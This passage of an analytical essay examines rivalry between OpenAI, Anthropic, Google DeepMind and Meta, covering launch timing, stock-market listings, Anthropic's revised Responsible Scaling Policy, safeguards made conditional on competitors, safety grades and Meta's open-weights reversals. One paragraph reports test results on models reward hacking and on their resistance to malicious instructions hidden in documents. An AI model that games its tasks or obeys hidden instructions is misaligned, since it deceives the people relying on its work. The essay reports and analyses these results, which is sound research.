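If the account is right, Anthropic's chatbot led OpenAI to release ChatGPT about three and a half months early. That matters less to the history of AI than the Reuters claim suggests. OpenAI already had the underlying model and two teams working on ways to use it, so it would probably have released something similar by spring. The AI boom would very likely still have happened, though perhaps a little later and with a different company leading it.

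Reuters' sources also don't describe any safety test that OpenAI dropped to meet the deadline. A two-week rush leaves less time for testing, but how much less depends on the testing OpenAI had already done.

Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back is a fairly good example of identity constraining a company, since Anthropic gave up the chance to be first. But the decision did not prevent a race. Altman reacted to a rumour and could not know how long Anthropic would wait, so the kind of pacing Fudenberg and Koh describe had little chance to begin.

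It is harder to say whether personal rivalry mattered. Any well-funded start-up with a chatbot might have worried OpenAI. As a rough comparison, OpenAI did not rush out a product after Google publicly demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021. Altman may have reacted more strongly to Anthropic because its founders had walked out on him. But Google had seemed reluctant to release LaMDA widely, and a start-up had less reputation to lose, so a chief executive with no personal grievance could also have been more worried about Anthropic.

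### Later launches and the race to the stock market

After ChatGPT, each company repeatedly changed course in response to the other.

| Date | First move | Response | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Anthropic works on a chatbot | OpenAI releases ChatGPT about two weeks after hearing of it | Four unnamed people |
| Late 2024 | OpenAI succeeds with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering | Amodei moves researchers to reasoning models | Three unnamed people |
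| Late 2025 | Anthropic improves its programming tool, Claude Code | OpenAI puts more resources into its own, Codex | Reuters, without a stated source |
| February 2026 | Anthropic launches an update | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex within an hour | Timing only |
| June 2026 | Anthropic announces a confidential filing to sell shares | OpenAI follows a week later | Timing, and unnamed people who describe a race |

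The February launches are the most striking, but Tech Brew (2026) reports only that they came within an hour of each other, which does not show that OpenAI planned the timing. If each company made ten major releases a year, at random times during about 2,000 working hours, the chance of at least one OpenAI release falling within an hour of an Anthropic release would be about 10%. If both companies also preferred the same time of day on the same three mornings a week, the chance would rise to about half. Deliberate timing is still quite likely, since a company with a finished model can easily move the announcement.

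Moving an announcement by a few hours has little effect on safety. OpenAI cannot have trained GPT-5.3-Codex in an hour, and had presumably tested it before that morning. The slower responses in the table matter more because they changed what hundreds of people worked on. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI evaluation company Arena, called the relationship "all-out war" and said people now expect each company to respond to the other's releases with one of its own.

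The same urgency affected the companies' plans to go public. In May many advisers expected OpenAI to file first. Executives at both companies pressed their bankers about the other's plans, and some banks separated the two teams to prevent leaks. Three people told Reuters that Altman clashed with his finance chief, Sarah Friar, over whether OpenAI could be ready in time, and that he told her to work it out or find other bankers and lawyers. Another unnamed person said Friar later told advisers that the leadership agreed on timing. Altman said publicly that he did not want to rush.

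Listing first also offered a financial advantage. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted by Reuters, points out that the first company to list can influence how investors expect all such companies to report their finances. Anthropic counts everything customers pay as revenue, including the part that goes to partners such as Amazon and Google, while OpenAI subtracts what it pays Microsoft. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in April that OpenAI considered Anthropic's figures inflated. Anthropic says it follows standard accounting practice. Two people said that Dresser wanted to reassure employees whom Anthropic's growth had demoralised, which is what social identity theory would predict when a group starts losing a comparison it cares about.

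### What ordinary competition would have produced

Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw's three conditions for rivalry fit OpenAI and Anthropic well by 2026. The companies are similar. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) observes that they are often not far apart intellectually or commercially, although Anthropic is more willing to confront people. They compete over models, staff, customers and investors. Their results have also become close. Anthropic spent about three years catching up after ChatGPT, then took the lead with programming tools in late 2025, a few months before the feud became fully public.

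The conditions explain the start of the hostility less well, because it began before Anthropic had a product and so before the companies had competed for anything. They fit the individuals better, since Amodei and Brockman were ambitious technical leaders of similar standing who fought repeatedly over projects and credit. Their quarrel seems to have spread from a few people to two companies, most of whose current employees joined after 2020 and never saw it.

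If people with no ties to OpenAI had founded Anthropic with the same models and money, most of the record would probably look similar. OpenAI would still have wanted to beat a competitor's chatbot to market, Anthropic would still have studied reasoning models once they worked, and both would have had financial reasons to go public first. OpenAI has also released products close to Google's events. It announced GPT-4o the day before Google's developer conference in May 2024, for example.

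The hostility itself would be harder to explain. Ordinary competitors don't usually call each other evil in private, where no customers can hear, or refuse to join hands for a photograph. Neither man gained anything obvious in New Delhi, and both looked petty. The employees' anger about a merger that the board had discussed only briefly also looks more like rivalry than calculation. The feud may have made the Super Bowl commercials harsher and Altman's reply angrier, but there is no good evidence that it made either company skip a particular safety test.

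The feud's effect on cooperation could be more important. Mint's *How the OpenAI-Anthropic feud could warp the future of AI* accepts that business rivalries can be good for consumers, but argues that this one breeds distrust and could end whatever agreement exists on safety practices. It quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who wanted the industry to unite against government interference and feared that this had become less likely.

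Events since March reflect better on the two companies. They still work together on some safety problems, according to 量子位, although almost nobody expects a real reconciliation. In September, Amodei wrote an essay calling for developers to pace their progress, and Altman endorsed it within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* The endorsement commits Altman to little, but he and Amodei can evidently still agree in public, despite despising each other, when they think the danger is serious enough.

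## Anthropic's attempt to make rivals compete on safety

Anthropic's founders wanted to build safer models than OpenAI, and they also expected a careful company that succeeded commercially to change how its competitors behaved. Dario Amodei calls this a race to the top, as opposed to a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts safety because the others do. If he is right, rivalry can reduce risk, because companies that hate losing to Anthropic will copy whatever helps it win, including its safeguards.

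### The causal claim

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes the aim as making safety "something on which AI companies compete". Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explained how this is meant to happen:

- Anthropic publishes its safety methods, and other companies adopt them.
- Responsible practices attract good recruits. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies almost always become much more interested in it.
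- Customers and the media sometimes add similar pressure.
- Detailed public analyses of the risks help society to oversee the whole industry.

Amodei concludes that Anthropic can make the total risk from AI lower than it would be without the company. This is a much stronger claim than that Anthropic's own models are safer. It could be false even if Anthropic were the most careful developer, because it depends on what the company causes others to do.

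He admits to a "real tension" in the strategy. It works best for the leading company, which has more power to raise others' standards, but being ahead also speeds up the field. Competitors clearly respond to Anthropic's successes, as OpenAI did when it put more resources into Codex. It is uncertain whether they copy its safeguards as readily as its products.

### Recruits and customers

There is reasonable evidence that AI researchers like working at Anthropic. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also estimated that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, and about 11 times as likely in the case of Google DeepMind.

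These ratios exaggerate the difference in appeal. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had more staff than Anthropic, so more people would move to Anthropic than from it even if everyone were equally willing to switch. The figures also don't record why people moved. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Anthropic's valuation reached $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion the following February. Shares in a company growing that fast are a good reason to join it and stay. Google DeepMind kept its staff almost as well without claiming to exist mainly for safety.

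The claim that the rejected companies then change their behaviour rests on Amodei's word. He doesn't name a company that changed or a practice it adopted, and he hears mostly from people who accepted his offer. A company that loses a candidate can also offer higher pay instead of changing its behaviour. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points to growing pay packages at the leading laboratories, including one from Meta reportedly worth more than $200 million.

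Hiring could work against the race to the top. If Anthropic attracts the researchers who care most about safety, fewer of them remain at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to argue with executives. Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic may have embarrassed OpenAI, but it also left OpenAI without one of the people most likely to object to its later decisions on safety.

Pressure from customers probably favours some kinds of safety over others. A business wants an AI agent that follows instructions and resists hackers, so developers have a commercial reason to work on both. Safeguards against biological weapons mainly protect people who are not customers. Dubach lists Pfizer and United Airlines among Anthropic's clients, but he describes their contracts as won in ordinary procurement contests, not as rewards for caution.

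### Who copied whom

Safety frameworks are the best test of copying because their dates are public. These are published company policies that set out which safeguards are required at each level of model capability. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and four other companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House |
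| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| October 2023 | Leading developers publish safety policies at the British government's request, before its AI summit |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promise to publish frameworks by the next summit |
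| February 2025 | Meta and xAI publish theirs around the time of that summit, in Paris |

Anthropic (2026) writes in its assessment of the policy that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". This is roughly right, since OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind eight. Anthropic adds that some companies now use classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what models answer) to block help with biological weapons, much as it does. If they took the idea from Anthropic, their classifiers are better evidence for the race to the top than the frameworks, because running a classifier costs more than publishing a document.

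In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic credits the basic idea of the framework to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and to emerging government proposals. It also says the policy helps it meet its White House and Seoul commitments. Dubach suggests that rivals may have developed similar frameworks in parallel because they faced similar regulatory pressure.

The dates suggest that both explanations are partly correct. Imitation may well explain why OpenAI moved so soon after Anthropic, although OpenAI had also made commitments to governments by then. Government pressure explains the later frameworks better. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul announcement, and Meta and xAI published theirs when their promise fell due. Job candidates seem unlikely to have caused that timing.

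A promise to a government did not always work either. Mistral, a French developer, and Z.ai, a Chinese one, also signed in Seoul. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, the institute was still urging both to publish a full framework. (The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, especially AI.)

Anthropic's example may also have influenced rivals through governments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from a research centre on AI governance, describes such frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. When one company already follows a rule, it is harder for others to tell legislators that the rule is impractical. This would still be an achievement for Anthropic, but rivals would be changing their practices because the law required it, rather than because of the competition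 that Amodei credits.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy before and after February 2026

Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

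On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels" | Anthropic's own plans, plus stricter recommendations for the industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone |
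| Pausing | "We will pause training" if a new model needs ASL-3 security that is not yet in place | A promise to delay only in two situations, both defined by what competitors are doing |
| Future safeguards | Requirements tied to capability thresholds | "Not hard commitments but rather public goals" |
| Reporting | Summaries of safety reports when Anthropic deploys a model | Reports on overall risk every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

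Some parts of the new policy are stricter. Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. If it goes ahead largely because competitors are creating much the same danger, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company. Anthropic now promises to tell the public more about the danger, but has dropped its promise to keep that danger below a fixed level regardless of what its rivals do.

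Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. First, its test results had become ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Second, the American government had turned from safety towards competitiveness and growth. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

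Its underlying argument is that if Anthropic paused while competitors carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company writes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. This is almost exactly the reasoning of the race models, even though Anthropic was supposed to show why a race to the bottom was avoidable.

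### Whether the policy constrained Anthropic

Anthropic says its old policy forced it to build better safeguards, including the classifiers, before it activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025. This is some evidence that the company's identity constrains its behaviour, but it comes only from Anthropic, which describes the burden as reasonable. Anthropic then dropped the unconditional promise before reaching the levels at which keeping it could have been ruinous, so the old pause clause was never severely tested.

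Anthropic had also loosened the policy in smaller ways. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of revisions that it finished one round of tests three days late in 2024. The next version of the policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six because, Anthropic says, the shorter deadline had led to rushed tests. In the same month that it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated employees, arguing that too few people could carry them out to affect the risk much. These reasons are sensible, but a company that can rewrite its own rules can usually find a sensible reason to change one that becomes inconvenient.

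Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) is a personal defence of the new version of Anthropic's policy. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but that people easily got the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast". A commenter on LessWrong replied that if the promise had always been conditional, Anthropic could have said so directly in the policy. The commenter considered the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one a massive change.

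The commenter's argument is stronger. Version 2.2 did contain a warning, but it was in a footnote and applied only if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic did not claim in February that any competitor had done so, but changed the main promise in anticipation.

Later versions restore a little of what Anthropic removed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too. Anthropic has since delayed a training run, which suggests that it can still be cautious without a rule that requires it. But outsiders can no longer point to a clause and say that Anthropic has broken it.

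### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Several developers now reserve the right to lower their safeguards, or not to adopt them, because of what a competitor does. The main clauses are these:

- **Anthropic, 2025.** If a competitor without equivalent safeguards poses a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own models would add little to the danger. It would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.
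- **Anthropic, 2026.** If it is clearly ahead with a model that could automate top-level research, it will delay until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match them, and delay if necessary. If a single competitor has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more, it will make a significant effort to match it but may not delay.
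- **OpenAI, 2025.** If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk.
- **Google DeepMind, 2025.** Whether it adopts the measures in its framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.
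- **Meta, 2025.** Its thresholds concern catastrophes that its model would uniquely make possible, so a danger that a rival's model already poses may not count.

The Future of Life Institute concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of them cited competitors when doing so. This is also copying, but it weakens safety commitments instead of strengthening them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have created a durable replacement.

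Conditional promises can be useful, because a company that matches its rivals' restraint rewards it, whereas one that will be careful whatever happens gives them no extra reason to be careful. Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing depends on that kind of response. The copying seen in the AI race experiment can help or harm safety, because two players who copy each other and start with the same choice, Safe or Unsafe, will keep making it for the whole race.

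The starting assumption is therefore crucial, and Anthropic has changed it. Under the 2025 footnote, it kept its safeguards unless a competitor was dangerously careless. Under the 2026 clause on matching, it has promised the stricter safeguards only if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor is being careful, so one secretive or careless company is enough to release it from the promise. If there were five such competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of providing that evidence, the chance of all five doing so would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The comparison with the experiment is imperfect because Anthropic still has safety plans that do not depend on anyone else.

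Anthropic also concedes that, unlike the players, it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. A developer that wrongly suspects a rival of cutting safeguards could cut its own, and the rival could then cite this as a reason to do the same. Companies with a history like OpenAI and Anthropic's seem especially likely to suspect each other.

The clause about being ahead makes company policy of Armstrong and colleagues' result that a larger lead allows more safety. Leads are now so short that the clause may rarely apply.

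### Grades, measurements and headcounts

If competition is pushing developers to improve safety, the others should be catching up with Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's grades offer a rough check. A panel of outside experts assigns them on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. The earlier scores come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
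| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.28 (C) | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C−) | 2.01 (C) | +0.25 |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.26 |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.58 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 0.47 (F) | +0.10 |

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all moved closer to Anthropic, as Amodei would predict, but xAI moved sharply away, and the average for the six companies barely changed (1.53 to 1.57). The improvements were not steady, since OpenAI had a C+ and DeepSeek a D in the winter edition between these two editions. The highest grade in 2026 for plans to prevent an existential catastrophe was a D+, shared by Anthropic and OpenAI.

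Small changes in these scores mean little, because the seven reviewers chose their own weights in 2026 and the institute had added measures of safety incidents and military use. The institute also counts answering its survey as an indicator, along with endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, perhaps because safer companies are more willing to answer or because answering raises the grade. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use.

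Tests of the models produce a different ranking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* covers results published in December 2026 by Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up. One test measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this least often (0.8%), followed by Anthropic's two best-scoring models (4.1%), while xAI's Grok 4.7 did it 50.9% of the time. Google's models were best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in documents, with Anthropic's close behind. Rivals may have caught up by copying Anthropic, but they had reason to fix these faults anyway, because customers dislike agents that cheat or are easily hijacked.

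Transparency has not obviously improved. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average company's score on a transparency index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers who compiled the index, from Stanford and other universities, had changed the criteria and added companies, so the true fall may be smaller. But Anthropic scored in the middle of the range, alongside Google, Meta and OpenAI, and if it were leading the others to be more transparent, it would score above them.

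Staffing might show priorities more directly than policies do. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) estimated in March that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. She calls the estimate rough, and it must depend heavily on who is counted. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to occupy 5–10% of its employees. Dubach puts its workforce at roughly 2,500 in late 2025, so that would be 125 to 250 people, enough to fill much of such a flight. Many of them would be protecting the company's models from theft, and Olson may reasonably have left them out. A headcount also doesn't measure computing power, which Leike's team at OpenAI had complained of lacking.

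### Does a safety identity license racing?

Critics argue that Anthropic's case for being at the frontier can justify almost any amount of acceleration. Staying there takes enormous revenue and ever larger models, which push competitors to move faster, and this gives Anthropic another reason to keep up. Employees who would refuse to join an ordinary race may join this one because they believe their side is the responsible one. Dubach notes that Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round in 2021, less than five years before investors valued it at $380 billion. In his view, it has become a frontier company that takes safety seriously, and its founding theory no longer describes it well.

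Amodei replies that the race to the top means showing that responsible practices are possible and using the market to spread them, not hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind. He argues that staying out of AI development would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian states. He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

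Anthropic's sacrifices count in its favour, and court records document at least one of them, its refusal to relax its limits on military use. The sacrifices show that the company sometimes puts its principles before money, but not that its existence makes the world safer. It makes the world safer only if the benefits of rivals copying its safety practices outweigh the harm from faster AI development. Suppose that Anthropic's example makes AI 10% less dangerous at any given speed, while the faster pace makes it 15% more dangerous. The total risk is then 0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035 times what it would have been if Anthropic had never existed. Nobody has measured either effect. Anthropic's promise to stop is also hard to rely on, because the company has not published what evidence would change its mind and has removed the clause that came closest to specifying it.

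Amodei no longer seems to think that setting an example is enough. In September he committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators into the company, and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. Felstead argues for direct cooperation between laboratories, such as testing each other's models and sharing reports of accidents, but warns that fear of competition law may deter them.

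Dubach proposes comparing how quickly safety practices spread with how quickly capabilities do, and thinks capabilities have spread faster. The dates partly support this. Meta and xAI published safety frameworks about 17 months after Anthropic did. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek and Anthropic both released their own within about five months. This is only one comparison, but a framework should have been much easier to copy than a reasoning model.

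## Google DeepMind and Meta: changes of identity inside large companies

OpenAI and Anthropic began as independent organisations, so their founders could decide what they stood for, though they later struggled to fund it. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratories belong to companies that make most of their money from advertising. DeepMind's founders wanted a scientific institute that would keep powerful AI out of any single company's hands, and Meta presented itself as the company that gave its models away, but neither has fully kept that identity.

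### What DeepMind's founders asked Google for

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders reportedly made the sale conditional on an ethics board. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* noted that outsiders did not know who would sit on the board or when Google would have to consult it. Facebook had apparently wanted DeepMind too, which gave the founders some bargaining power. Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, said in a 2015 interview that Google had also agreed to keep DeepMind's technology out of military and intelligence work.

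Hassabis hoped to manage the dangers of AI by gathering the best developers in one team. *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, describes how the founding of OpenAI ended that hope. Elon Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman had attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board and heard its plans, and Hassabis was angry that they then used what they had heard. Seven years before ChatGPT, OpenAI's founders already believed they were protecting the world from Hassabis, and some people at DeepMind saw OpenAI as a betrayal.

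DeepMind's founders tried to become more independent of Google. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Verge Today, they suggested giving DeepMind the legal structure of a non-profit, arguing that no single company should control the AI they were working on. Google replied that this made no sense given how much it had spent. TechYes reports that DeepMind lost £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019. In 2021 DeepMind told its staff that the talks were over.

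The founders went from a strong position to a weak one when they sold DeepMind. But a non-profit structure might not have protected them. OpenAI's non-profit board had the legal control that DeepMind wanted, and it still could not keep Sam Altman from returning after it dismissed him in 2023.

### ChatGPT and the merger with Google Brain

Fearing for its search business, Google declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). About five months later, DeepMind's leader, Hassabis, told Mallaby that this was "wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn" (quoted in *Book review*). The threatened business was mostly Google's, and DeepMind had no search engine to defend, but Hassabis was now talking about the threat as Google's executives did.

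In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote in *Google DeepMind* (Pichai and Hassabis) that a single team with Google's computing power would "significantly accelerate" progress and help to build AI "more safely and responsibly". In *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023), Hassabis told staff that they needed to work faster and simplify how they made decisions. Neither man mentioned OpenAI. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind.

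Their explanation fits the timing better than the official one. The scientific case for combining the two laboratories had existed for years, but Google acted on it less than five months after ChatGPT came out. Still, Google would probably have responded in much the same way to any company that threatened search, so this looks like structural competition, and the old grievance between DeepMind and OpenAI isn't needed to explain it.

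### Research culture and publication

The merger changed how researchers worked. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026) summarises Mallaby's account of "strike teams", a method Hassabis had brought to DeepMind from making video games. After the merger, he used it to move researchers onto shared code and towards defined goals. This seems to have worked commercially. Gemini overtook OpenAI's models on benchmarks within two and a half years, and by Nolan's account Gemini 3 led OpenAI to declare its own code red in late 2025.

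Publishing also became harder. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with seven current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had introduced tougher vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The company said its policies still allowed teams to publish and contribute to the wider field. It had a good commercial reason for caution, because OpenAI had built its GPT models on the Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. But publication was a large part of what made DeepMind a scientific institution, so the restrictions changed the workplace considerably for researchers who had joined for that reason.

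By 2026 some staff were exhausted. One engineer told Nolan they had worked 60-hour weeks for a long time because "it is a race". In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper left for Anthropic. Jumper had shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and is probably DeepMind's best-known scientific achievement.

In August Hassabis stopped running the laboratory and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over without the title of chief executive, reporting to Pichai. Three engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to California, and one said people were upset about losing "identity as DeepMind". Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

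The change may have been smaller than it looked. Peers argues in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day. Hassabis more or less confirmed this in his note to staff, published in Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which said the Gemini models had been in Kavukcuoglu's hands "for a while". Hassabis also wrote proudly that DeepMind had become "the AI engine room of Google", a role far from that of the institute he had once argued for, which no single company should control.

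### The pledge against AI for weapons

Google published its AI Principles in 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. In them, the company promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. The pledge had some influence at first. Later that year Google decided not to bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because the work might conflict with the principles, although it also lacked some of the required security certifications.

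Google removed the pledge in February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained why in a blog post. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other things. They also argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology since 2018.

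These reasons concern rivalry between countries rather than companies, but dropping the pledge was also good for business. The pledge had kept Google out of a large market, and Google signed a contract for classified Pentagon work 14 months after dropping it. A belief that democracies should lead doesn't obviously require a company to drop its ban on weapons entirely. Google could have kept the ban and added exceptions for particular defensive uses.

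Hassabis took part in this even though he had spoken in 2015 about keeping DeepMind's technology out of military hands. Turner, who resigned over the Pentagon contract, writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis insisted Google's principles "haven't changed". That can be true only of the broad values, because Google has removed the specific promise. Some staff had taken that promise seriously, and Nolan traces a union drive by London employees to its removal.

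### Openness as Meta's identity

Meta released its first Llama model in February 2023 and then built what Quartz (2026) calls its "AI identity" around open releases. This identity depended on a contrast with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which did not release the weights of their best models.

In 2024, Mark Zuckerberg said that releasing Llama openly "doesn't undercut our revenue" as it would for closed providers, because Meta did not depend on selling access to models (Fortune, 2025). Free models also make it harder for rivals to charge for theirs. Openness cost Meta relatively little and may have cost its competitors more, so it was weak evidence of principle when judged by what a company gives up for its identity.

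Meta's position changed after Llama 4 disappointed in April 2025. The two Llama 4 models scored only 18 and 13 on a model intelligence index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. According to *Life After Llama*, critics also accused Meta of letting benchmark answers into the training data. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer. It offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and put its new recruits into a unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

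At the end of July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta should share the benefits of superintelligence "as broadly as possible". Bellan (2025), in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models*, highlighted Zuckerberg's caveat that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

The new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. It scored 52 on the same index, close behind the leaders. It was the first Meta model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Meta offered outside developers only a private preview, making Muse Spark even more closed than its rivals' paid models (Fortune, 2026). Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

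eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* reports that Meta gave safety as its reason for withholding the weights. There is some support for this in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), which is dated 20 days after the launch. Meta concluded that its safeguards reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels "for release in Meta AI", its own assistant. This doesn't imply that the weights would be safe to publish, because anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards. However, Muse Spark was also the first Meta model in some time that competitors might have wanted to copy, and Meta had spent enormous sums on it. Safety and commercial interest both pointed towards closing it.

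### The return to open weights

In July 2026 Meta signed an open letter with Nvidia, Microsoft and others calling for wider use of open-weight models (Scott, 2026, *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*). In August Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay defending openness. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) quotes him as writing that treating "an extreme concentration of power" as the only safe path seemed "inherently problematic". This criticism is awkward coming from Zuckerberg, who holds a majority of Meta's votes. The American Conservative quotes him contrasting Meta with "most other labs", which he said were building AI for companies, governments and other institutions.

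Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, reports that Zuckerberg also used the essay to present American open models as the answer to Chinese ones, and to ask Washington to remove obstacles such as limits on training data. An open company can contrast its values with those of closed American rivals, but it needs another way to distinguish itself from foreign rivals that are just as open.

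Meta's releases have been less consistent than its arguments:

| Date | Model | Weights | Meta's position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 to April 2025 | Llama family | Open | Openness does not hurt Meta's revenue |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed | Hopes to open later versions |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, small enough for a laptop | Open | Wide access prevents concentrated power |
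| 12 October 2026 | Wonder and Wonder Full | Closed | They rival the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open | The most capable American open-weight model |

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave it extra safety training because users can modify it. Meta also said the model had passed its release criteria. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg had promised in August that an independent board would have the power to approve such criteria.

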